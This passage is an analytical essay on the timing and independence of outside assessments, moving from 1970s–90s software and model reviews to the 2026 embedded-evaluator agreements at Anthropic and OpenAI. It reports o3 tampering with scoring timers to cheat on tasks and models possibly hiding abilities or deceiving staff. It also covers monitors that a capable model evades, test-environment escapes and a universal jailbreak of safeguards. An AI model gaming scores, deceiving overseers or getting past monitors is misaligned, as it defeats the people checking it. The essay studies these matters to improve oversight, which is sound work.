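The time saved by catching a flaw early probably varies too much to express as one ratio. A wrong sign in a line of code may take ten minutes to correct at any stage, but splitting a coal model's single Midwestern region into several means redoing months of work. An early assessor should therefore spend most of the time on the model's structure and leave ordinary coding errors until the code is stable.

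### How many faults a review finds

The invented 0.8 chance that a review finds a serious fault is rather optimistic. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch between 31 and 93 percent of defects, with a median of around 60 percent. If the chance is 0.6 for both dates, the break-even survival chance rises from 56 to 64 percent.

They also report that about 80 percent of defects come from 20 percent of a program's modules, and that about half the modules have no defects. So the chance of a serious fault, 0.3 in the example, varies widely between components. If it is 0.1, early review is worthwhile only when the component is at least 87 percent likely to survive, but if it is 0.8, a 33 percent chance of survival is enough. A sponsor can't know these chances in advance, but complicated components and ones that reuse heavily altered code tend to have more defects. An assessor who starts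 with those can justify early work on parts that may well be dropped.

Neal and colleagues provide some evidence that assessors find errors later when early documents are missing. They studied outside checks on software that updated data for the Space Shuttle on launch day. The assessors, from the contractor Intermetrics, identified 695 errors in nine components. Five components had the usual requirements and design documents, and the assessors found about 88 percent of their 170 errors before coding. The other four lacked some or all of those documents, and the assessors found only about 25 percent of their 525 errors before coding and most of the rest during it.

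These percentages are shares of the errors the assessors eventually found, so they don't measure how many the assessors missed. Neal and colleagues also did not account for differences in the components' size and complexity. But the difference in the percentages is large, and assessors plausibly find few faults when a component has no written design to examine. In that case, a sponsor may do better to pay for the design document first and the review afterward.

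Neal and colleagues concluded that outside checking was most cost-effective when it started at the beginning. However, they had no data on the actual cost of repairs and relied on earlier studies such as Boehm's for the savings, so any doubts about Boehm's ratios also apply to their conclusion.

### What independent verification and validation costs

Estimates of the assessor's fee are fairly consistent. Arthur and Nance (1996) cite the software engineer Robert Lewis's recommendation to set aside 16 to 17 percent of the development budget, or 3 to 4 percent of the software's lifetime cost. Their 2000 paper, *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, quotes a wider range from Lewis of 10 to 18 percent, with the lower figures for large projects.

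The developer's time is harder to predict. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory assigned independent assessment teams to two of the satellite projects that Page describes, both begun in October 1979, and compared those projects with two begun in 1978. A typical project of this kind took about eight staff-years and produced 57,000 lines of code. The assessors worked for the same contractor as the developers but in a different part of the company. They checked the requirements and design, ran their own system tests and reported everything they found, but they were not allowed to fix anything. Their work was 16 to 18 percent of the development effort.

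The best result concerned requirements. As a share of all recorded errors, requirements errors were 84 to 90 percent lower than on the earlier projects, and there were very few late surprises. The laboratory only began recording errors when coding started, so it inferred that the assessors had caught these problems earlier. The other results were disappointing:

- Complex design errors did not become less common.
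- The share of errors found after acceptance testing began fell only slightly, from 18 and 23 percent on the earlier projects to 16 and 18 percent.
- The error rate in operation was worse than the average for this kind of software.
- The two projects together cost about 85 percent more per line of code than the two earlier ones.

Much of the extra effort came from the developers, whose own work took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, about 30 percent more than the usual 1.7. The laboratory had expected interaction with the assessors to add about 10 percent. Page called the trial a management headache, partly because the assessors and developers competed for the same unreliable computers. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, the laboratory's paper on the trial, concluded that the method had helped neither the process nor the product in these cases.

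Two projects on each side are too few to settle much, and Page blamed some of the result on mistakes people make when first trying a method. Page still expected independent checks to pay for themselves on projects of at least 10 to 12 staff-years, or 5 to 6 for flight software, which must be more reliable. The trial does suggest that a sponsor should count the developer's time when budgeting for a review. In the invented example, doubling *a* from 10 to 20 person-days moves the balance from 56 to about 71 percent.

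An experiment funded by NASA's Langley Research Center had much more favorable results. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999) reported it in a journal article, *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation*. According to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*, a technical report on the study, two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one group had an independent team checking its work. The researchers recorded when each group found its faults and how long it took to remove them, then tested how well the finished systems worked.

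Arthur and Nance, summarizing the results in 2000, wrote that the group with independent checks found errors a full phase earlier and needed half as much effort to remove them. The group also wrote better documentation, and its finished system was substantially more robust. A 1996 Virginia Tech report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection*, had described earlier detection and faster removal in an experiment with the same design.

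Because both groups worked from the same requirements, this comparison is cleaner than the satellite projects, where each team built something different. But with only one group on each side, the effect of the assessors is hard to separate from the ability of the developers. The study's significance tests help account for chance variation between individual faults, but they can't rule out that one group was better. Halving the effort of removing faults also isn't the same as halving the cost of the project, because the assessors have to be paid.

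Both trials found that outside checks help with requirements, which fits a 1981 study by Radatz that Arthur and Nance cite. Radatz estimated that checks starting with the requirements saved between 92 and 180 percent of their own cost, while checks starting with coding saved only 20 to 28 percent. If these estimates are even roughly right, an assessor who misses the requirements stage loses most of the financial benefit of starting early. Requirements also take little effort to read and are quite likely to survive, so the comparison favors assessing them even without these savings.

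Outside testing can replace internal testing instead of adding to it. *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory* (Waligora and Coon) reports that in 1992 the laboratory replaced two successive rounds of functional testing with a single round run by an independent team, and the developers stopped doing functional system tests themselves. This arrangement brings in independent testers late, but it avoids paying two groups to do much the same work.

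NASA now decides which projects need outside software checks mainly by what is at stake. A missed fault in a spacecraft can do so much harm that the savings on repairs hardly matter. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires outside checks for all Category 1 projects, the most important class, once they reach an early milestone, Key Decision Point A. The same rule covers Category 2 projects whose payloads are in the two classes with the least tolerance for risk.

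### How much federal modeling work went unused

GAO's 1976 report on federally funded models gives some idea of how often whole models are abandoned or go unused. GAO surveyed organizations in the Pacific Northwest and identified 519 models that had cost about $39 million. Of these, 379 were complete and in use, 17 were complete but unused, 121 were still in development, and developers had abandoned 2 before completion. About 95 percent of the models no longer in development were in use.

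This is almost certainly too high. Two out of 519 is suspiciously few, and organizations may have forgotten their abandoned models or preferred not to mention them. Saul Gass told a 1977 workshop that recent surveys had left a general impression that many models were little used and soon forgotten. The National Bureau of Standards published the proceedings as *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models*.

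GAO also examined 57 of the more expensive models in detail. Together they had cost about $21 million, and 33 had run into serious management problems. Unused models accounted for about $1.6 million, or roughly 8 percent of the total, and cost overruns came to another $1.1 million. Some models were up to four years late. These figures cover whole models, so they leave out the equations and data sets that developers discarded while building a successful one.

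A university received $100,000 to model traffic on forest roads, and the government then paid a private firm $60,000 to evaluate and test the result. The model could calculate where to put passing places on single-lane roads, but it couldn't help design roads with more than one lane. The government seldom built single-lane roads, so nobody used the model. A reviewer could have learned this in an afternoon by asking what kind of roads the government built.

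The agency sponsoring a model of forest land use in western Washington spent $328,200 on it, then provided another $249,600 to document and validate it so that others could use it. Officials at two of the three agencies it was meant for said they didn't expect to use it even with better documentation. The state, for instance, owned little land in the river basin the model covered.

In the formula, a late assessor spends nothing on parts that are later discarded. These two cases show that this assumption favors late assessment too much, because a finished model can still turn out to be useless. They also show that an early reviewer may persuade the sponsor to stop, a benefit the formula omits. GAO's remedy was to price each phase of a contract separately, so that the government could end the project after any phase without paying for the rest.

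Other cases concerned single parts. Two agencies spent $400,000 on three groundwater models, each for a different area of a river basin. One of the three was useless because there was too little data on water levels from before irrigation began. An early assessor could have checked for those records without a working program.

GAO also found expensive late repairs. A contractor was to model the temperature of water released from dams for $50,000. After an $8,000 overrun, the government spent another $95,840 to make the model do what its users needed. A military model of air defense cost about $900,000 and then needed an estimated $400,000 and two more years, because the parties had not fully agreed on the specifications before the detailed design began. GAO did not estimate what earlier corrections would have cost, so neither case gives a ratio of late to early repair costs. But both faults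 concerned what the model was for, which people can discuss before anyone writes a program.

### What lasts in AI development

AI developers discard much of what they produce during development. A training run can produce many checkpoints, but the public may only ever use one model developed from the last checkpoint. Developers may also test a dozen training mixtures (the proportions of web text, computer code, conversations and other material that a model learns from) on small models, then use one for the large run.

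If the developer will certainly replace a checkpoint, it won't get a late review, so an early review can't save work later. The only direct reason to assess it is the harm it could do in the meantime. With the invented numbers, an early review takes 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 person-days and prevents the harm 24 percent of the time, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about 47 person-days. A checkpoint that can run programs with access to the company's network could very easily do that much harm, but one that only answers test questions on an isolated computer probably couldn't.

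Testing a checkpoint can also reveal a fault that could carry over to later checkpoints, such as the gap in the training examples for Claude Opus 4. When judging whether a test for such faults is worthwhile, the assessor should consider the chance that the training procedure will be kept, which is much higher than the chance that the checkpoint will be. Automated tests also cost little, so a developer can run them on many checkpoints and reserve the expensive human experts for the few that matter.

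The best time to assess a training mixture is after the developer has chosen it and before the large training run starts. While the developer is still comparing a dozen mixtures, assessing them is a poor use of an assessor's time because most will be discarded. The chosen mixture deserves careful review because a serious mistake in it could mean repeating months of training. An intermediate date was also best in the example of the two designs. The period between the choice and the run may last only a few days, so the assessor has to arrange access in advance.

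Test environments last much longer, often serving one model after another. They consist of the simulated computers, tasks and scoring programs that developers use to train and evaluate models. A faulty task, like those METR found, can distort each model's results until somebody fixes the task. A gap in an environment's isolation matters even more, since every model that runs there may be able to get out, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation.

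A developer is also likely to keep most of its safeguards and procedures from one model to the next, and an assessor can examine many of them before the next model exists. Safeguards include limits on what a model can reach, monitoring of its actions and ways to shut it down. Procedures determine who may give a model more access, what evidence that person needs and what happens after an incident.

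However, rechecking safeguards takes more work than the small u in the example suggests. A monitor that catches one model's attempts to break a rule may miss those of a more capable model, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed. The assessor therefore has to retest the safeguard when either the model or the safeguard changes. A written rule about who approves wider access needs less frequent checking, but the assessor should still find out whether staff follow it.

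When the budget is limited, it makes sense to assess the isolation of the test environments and the limits on access first, ideally before a new model runs there. The tasks and scoring programs could come next, then the chosen training mixture. Detailed work on a checkpoint can usually wait until the developer is about to give it more access or release it. The sponsor has to keep enough money to test the release candidate, because none of the early work shows how the released model will treat its users.

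## Whether contracts and independence permit assessors inside the developer

An outside assessor who wants to review a training mixture in the few days before a large run needs a desk, a login and a signed agreement before the developer chooses the mixture. Developers used to give that kind of access only to their own staff. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some of it to outside assessors, on terms that differ considerably.

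Some of the obstacles to placing assessors inside the developer are contractual. The two parties have to agree on how to protect the developer's secrets, who owns the findings, who pays for the work, who is liable if the assessor leaks something or makes a damaging mistake, and how much the public will see. If both are willing, they can settle all of this in writing, though this may take their lawyers months.

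Other obstacles are ethical, and a contract would not remove them. An assessor who has advised a team may end up judging the results of that advice. Assessors who work closely with a team for months also find it harder to report findings that would embarrass it. An assessor who learns how a model works could use that knowledge to build a competing one. An assessor who finds something dangerous may feel obliged to warn the public, whatever the contract requires, and the secrecy clause that reassures the developer can make this conflict worse by forbidding the warning.

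### How the energy assessors worked with developers

EPRI's contracts at first covered the assessors but not the developers. When the MIT group examined the Regionalized Electricity Model, Baughman and his colleagues responded to drafts and corrected their code without pay. They still had a fairly strong reason to cooperate, because Baughman's reputation was at stake.

The lack of a contract was a risk to both sides. Baughman could have stopped answering questions at any time, and with documentation as poor as ICF's, the assessors would not have got far without the developer. Baughman, in turn, had no agreed right to see a settled draft. Later contracts included the developers and guaranteed them a chapter of the report for their reply.

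The reply chapter was a good idea because it lets a developer who thinks an assessor has misread the model explain why in the same volume, where readers can compare the two arguments. This gives the developer much less excuse for demanding a veto. But a reply can't protect a trade secret once the assessor has published it, so the chapter only helps with disagreements about substance.

An assessor can remain independent even when the contract includes the developers. Here the money came from EPRI, which wanted to know whether it could rely on the model. When a sponsor pays a developer to answer questions, the assessor has no obligation to the developer, so this is much less worrying than a developer paying the assessor.

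Lady noted in the National Bureau of Standards proceedings that more and more people thought the developer had to be intensively involved in an assessment. But he considered who should assess a model, and who should receive the results, to be among the unresolved questions. He also saw assessment as an intermediary between a model's builders and its users. Both sides have to trust an intermediary, which is harder if one of them has set all its terms.

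Kresge's rule that assessors must never build an improved version of the model addressed both the conflict of interest and the fear of competition. A commercial firm such as ICF was presumably more concerned about competition.

EPRI paid for the assessment, intended to use the model, and could decline to use it if the report was unfavorable, so it had both a reason to want an honest answer and some power over the developer. AI assessors usually have no such client and negotiate directly with the company they will examine. The donors who pay their salaries have no say over what the company must show.

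### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised something similar on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The idea had some precedent, since METR had reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring.

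Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire. Apollo Research and METR were already testing models for both companies. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behavior, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model from its internal numbers.

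| Assessor and developer | Main subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models would covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Redactions; remarks by staff need confirmation |
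| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and requested delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redactions; nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
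| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internals of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Most of this assessment happens early. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers, then whether they tried to do so while staff were using them. An assessor who received only the release candidate would struggle to answer either question.

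Of Anthropic's outside evaluators, the METR team has the broadest access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that its six members have company computers and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The others, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

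OpenAI gives each assessor the access its project needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, and says plainly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

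Limiting the scope may be reasonable, since six weeks of studying OpenAI's own tests might produce a more useful report than six weeks of looking around the company without a set focus. METR can also choose its own priorities within the training run. Without that freedom, the developer could steer the work toward parts it already knew were fine. But a fixed scope weakens one of the main arguments for embedding assessors, which is that they may notice a problem nobody thought to ask about. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, so readers should at least be able to see what limits the company set.

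Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's original promise. OpenAI said the program fulfilled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The program may fulfill that pledge, but Altman had promised more than the pledge did.

### Who pays the assessors

Payment has been one of the easier problems. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not leave it without funds. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

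Independence is one of the qualities Anthropic looks for in an evaluator, which it says should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for an embedded assessor to achieve. Even if the company pays it nothing, the assessor relies on the company's machines and on accounts the company can close.

Goodfire is a less clear case because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also mentioned a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing an offer that large is some evidence of independence, but a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might one day buy it.

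This doesn't make Goodfire's work less valuable, but someone else should judge whether the finished model is safe. Kresge's rule against building improved versions would have separated the two jobs, whereas OpenAI describes Goodfire as an assessor in its program, alongside METR and Transluce.

Apollo has a milder version of the problem. It worked with OpenAI to test training meant to stop models from scheming, and now it will assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. If Apollo's earlier advice shaped that training, Apollo will partly be judging its own influence. It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, while assessing whether OpenAI would detect subversion. Apollo's experience with both subjects is a good reason to choose it, and a conflict of this size is probably manageable if Apollo discloses it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off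 periods.

### Redaction, delay and veto

Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), so it cannot stop a report. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's terms are similar. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication, which makes sense when a report describes a security hole that OpenAI has not yet fixed. But even a short delay could matter a great deal if the finding is about a model that staff are already using.

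The ban on bad-faith redactions is useful but hard to enforce, because embarrassing facts about a model are often confidential too. Suppose an assessor finds that an unreleased model got around a monitor in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The number is unfavorable, but it might also help an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI could ask in good faith for the assessor to remove it, and readers would learn only that the monitor sometimes fails.

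Transluce's agreement is stricter. It does not allow Transluce to publish results about models available only inside OpenAI, including one that Transluce will examine. This comes close to defeating the public purpose of an early assessment, because the public learns only about models already released, even though the developer learns about any faults in time to fix them. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the model's developers will see the unpublished results.

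Developers have reason to be cautious, since an assessor may work with several rivals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but a breach of an assessor's computers could expose a developer's secrets. Working on the developer's equipment reduces this risk but lets the developer see more of what the assessor is doing.

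A contract should also cover liability. If an assessor leaks a very valuable training method, the developer will want compensation that a small nonprofit could not pay. An assessor might also need protection if the developer sues over a report. Transluce's published list of terms covers access, pay, staff selection and disputes, but not liability.

### METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic

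METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the best evidence so far of what deep access can produce. It examines how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Nobody could have determined this properly from public information, because the newest models had not been released and the older ones had been used inside the company well before their launch.

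*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared data with METR from August 12 to October 29. The company had announced employee-like access only two weeks before the end of that period, and it could decline individual requests throughout. The arrangement therefore tested generous data sharing more than it tested placing assessors inside the company. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and records of staffing and computing power. It also interviewed about 15 employees. It neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

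The central calculation compared the rate of improvement before and after October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and plotted each model's score against a date. For a model that Anthropic never released, the natural date is the day it became available to most employees, which only an insider would know.

In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only uncertainty in measuring each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

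Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence beyond the benchmarks, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the speedup to AI. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

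The access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

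This correction is modest, and "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true. But it matters near a safety policy's threshold, because readers could easily take "less than two" to mean comfortably less, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not tell how close the estimate was.

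The assessment is also good evidence that METR could publish a conclusion Anthropic might not have chosen to publicize. A finding that Anthropic disputed would be a better test of the arrangement, since Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Redaction affected the evidence more than the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

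Anthropic's reason is fairly good. If the missing evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the risk METR was studying. But readers can't tell whether each removal was necessary. In the 1970s, an energy model's critics could at least argue over the published runs. A second assessor with METR's access could check the missing evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would help without revealing any more of the evidence.

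### Contact with employees

Documents and test scores leave out much of what a company knows about its models. The MIT assessors learned a lot about the Wharton model by talking with the people who built it, and METR's interviews at Anthropic helped it judge why research was moving faster. Contracts can also cause the most trouble in these conversations, because the employee has signed one as well as the assessor.

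On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

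The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job includes talking to METR can still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. Without seeing the messages and the rules, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach or treated ordinary cooperation as one. The effect on other employees may be similar either way. If they don't know what the rules allow, the safest course is to tell an assessor as little as possible.

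OpenAI's November agreements set clearer but restrictive limits. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report something awkward therefore can't do so quietly.

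Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out an assessor's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

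Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. There is a decent argument for this restriction, because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong and outsiders can easily misunderstand, as the MIT assessors did early on with the Regionalized Electricity Model. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to answer. But Apollo still can't tell readers what the employee said, even if three colleagues said the same thing.

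A confidential channel would be better. The assessor could receive concerns from any employee, keep the employee's name private and look for evidence in the company's records. OpenAI could still prohibit employees from handing over specific secrets, such as a model's full parameters, while promising not to punish them for reporting a concern to an approved assessor. The promise would not settle what happened in October, but employees would know what they could report without being punished.

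### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded assessment by comparing it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison helps explain how an outsider can work inside a company for years, but it exaggerates the assessor's power because bank examiners have legal authority. A bank can't remove an examiner for writing a harsh report, and the regulator can order the bank to change its behavior.

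Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it and that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

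In its November assessment, METR told the public something useful that was unclear in Anthropic's own report, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But METR's influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes. Bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, which they can do because the regulator can act on them. An assessor with no power to give orders loses much more when a company redacts its evidence.

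Even examiners with legal powers can become too deferential. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the bank's president. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that staff were often reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised or to disagree with their own superiors. One person told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. That was one person's impression, and Beim conducted his interviews after a financial crisis, when people had reason to look for what had gone wrong. If three weeks were typical, though, moving examiners to a new bank every few years would come far too late. The report also suggests that the examiners' own organization can be as much of a problem as their friendships at the bank.

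*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides better statistical evidence. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule. Because neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is, a difference in ratings probably reflects the examiners more than the bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did.

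The study looked at agencies taking turns, so it doesn't show whether an individual examiner becomes more lenient after five years in the same building. The researchers linked the difference partly to state regulators' concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. The priorities of an examiner's employer may therefore matter more than how long the examiner stays.

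For AI companies, this argument supports alternating between assessor organizations more than it supports rotating one organization's staff. If METR replaced all six of its people at Anthropic every year, the newcomers might belong to the same social circle and share the same views about which risks matter. They would also have to learn the company's systems from scratch. A different organization, reviewing the same evidence every second year, would be more likely to notice what METR tended to overlook. Long residence is less of a concern at OpenAI for now, since Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are so short that the assessors may leave before they fully understand the company.

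### What the contracts have not settled

By the end of 2026, contracts had solved the problem of giving outside assessors access. Assessors can examine unreleased models and training records without being paid by the developer, and the developer can protect its secrets without having a veto over the conclusions. These obstacles were serious, but it would now be hard to argue that legal problems prevent a company from letting outsiders in early.

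Assessors' right to publish is only partly secure. They can usually report their main conclusions and describe how redactions affected those conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results about an internal-only model. Contracts have done less to prevent assessors from becoming loyal to the developer or judging their own advice. Disclosure and cooling-off periods help with obvious conflicts of interest, such as a job offer from the company, but don't help much when assessors like the developer's staff they work with.

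A duty to warn is the hardest remaining problem. Suppose that in January 2027 Transluce found an internal-only model deceiving the staff who use it, and OpenAI decided to keep using it anyway. Transluce could report this to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, directly if necessary. That is much better than having nobody to tell, but the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. If the committee sided with the company, Transluce would have to choose between keeping its agreement and warning the public.

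A better contract would let the assessor report an urgent danger, with the technical details, to a named government body. The assessor could then tell the public that it had made a report, without revealing the developer's secrets. The contract could also require the company to give public notice if it ended the assessor's access early, so that it could not quietly remove an assessor just before an unwelcome report. These clauses would not give an assessor the powers of a bank examiner, but they would make it harder for a developer to conceal a danger and the assessor's warning about it.

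## Whether a late assessment leaves time to act on it

Most outside testing of AI models still happens late. Assessors receive a nearly finished model a week or two before its release, usually through an API, which lets their programs send prompts to the model and collect its answers. Embedded assessment only began in the fall of 2026, so most of the published evidence comes from these late tests.

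Suppose a company gives assessors ten working days and releases the model the day after. The assessors might spend two days getting the model to run properly in their software, five running tests, and three reading the answers and writing a report. If they report a serious fault on the tenth day, the company can't retrain the model in time and the assessors can't test a repaired version. The company can still postpone or cancel the release in an afternoon, but doing so disappoints customers and may let a competitor get ahead.

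Starting earlier gives assessors more days, but it doesn't solve the other problems that weaken the results of late tests. Assessors may have too little access to the model or to the company's records, or their tests may no longer measure what the model can do.

### Too few days

In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. Two months later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason at length before answering. METR's work on them took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card.

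METR still considered this a short time for testing. In a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, it warned that it had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected the models to score higher with more effort from testers. Rushed tests like this tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, which is more dangerous just before a release than overestimating them.

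OpenAI also wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of both models as well as the final launch candidates. But when it described METR's work, it mentioned only "earlier checkpoints". Both statements can be true, since METR may have received the launch candidates too late to use them, or only other groups may have tested them. A reader could easily take the general statement to mean that METR's results described the released models.

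METR did find something important in those 15 days. In roughly 1 percent of its task attempts, o3 tried to cheat for a high score. On one task, the model had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, and in 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that the program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR counted successful cheating as failure and estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini.

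OpenAI published these findings and released the models. METR didn't think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, so it had given OpenAI no strong reason to wait. But it objected to the method, and The Decoder quoted its view that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself." According to OpenAI's summary, outsiders who start testing after training ends can give only limited assurances, partly because a model might be hiding its abilities, and testing during development could help. METR's criticism is more credible because it used the method itself.

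Fifteen days was probably near the upper end of what OpenAI allowed at the time. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced technology, OpenAI put its longest period of continuous outside access at more than two weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered more than three weeks but declined to name its assessors, so its answer is hard to check. xAI had not commissioned any independent testing before release.

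Extra days are most useful after an assessor finds a fault. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to release a version to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

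The institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around such safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final setup blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final setup, and OpenAI released the model.

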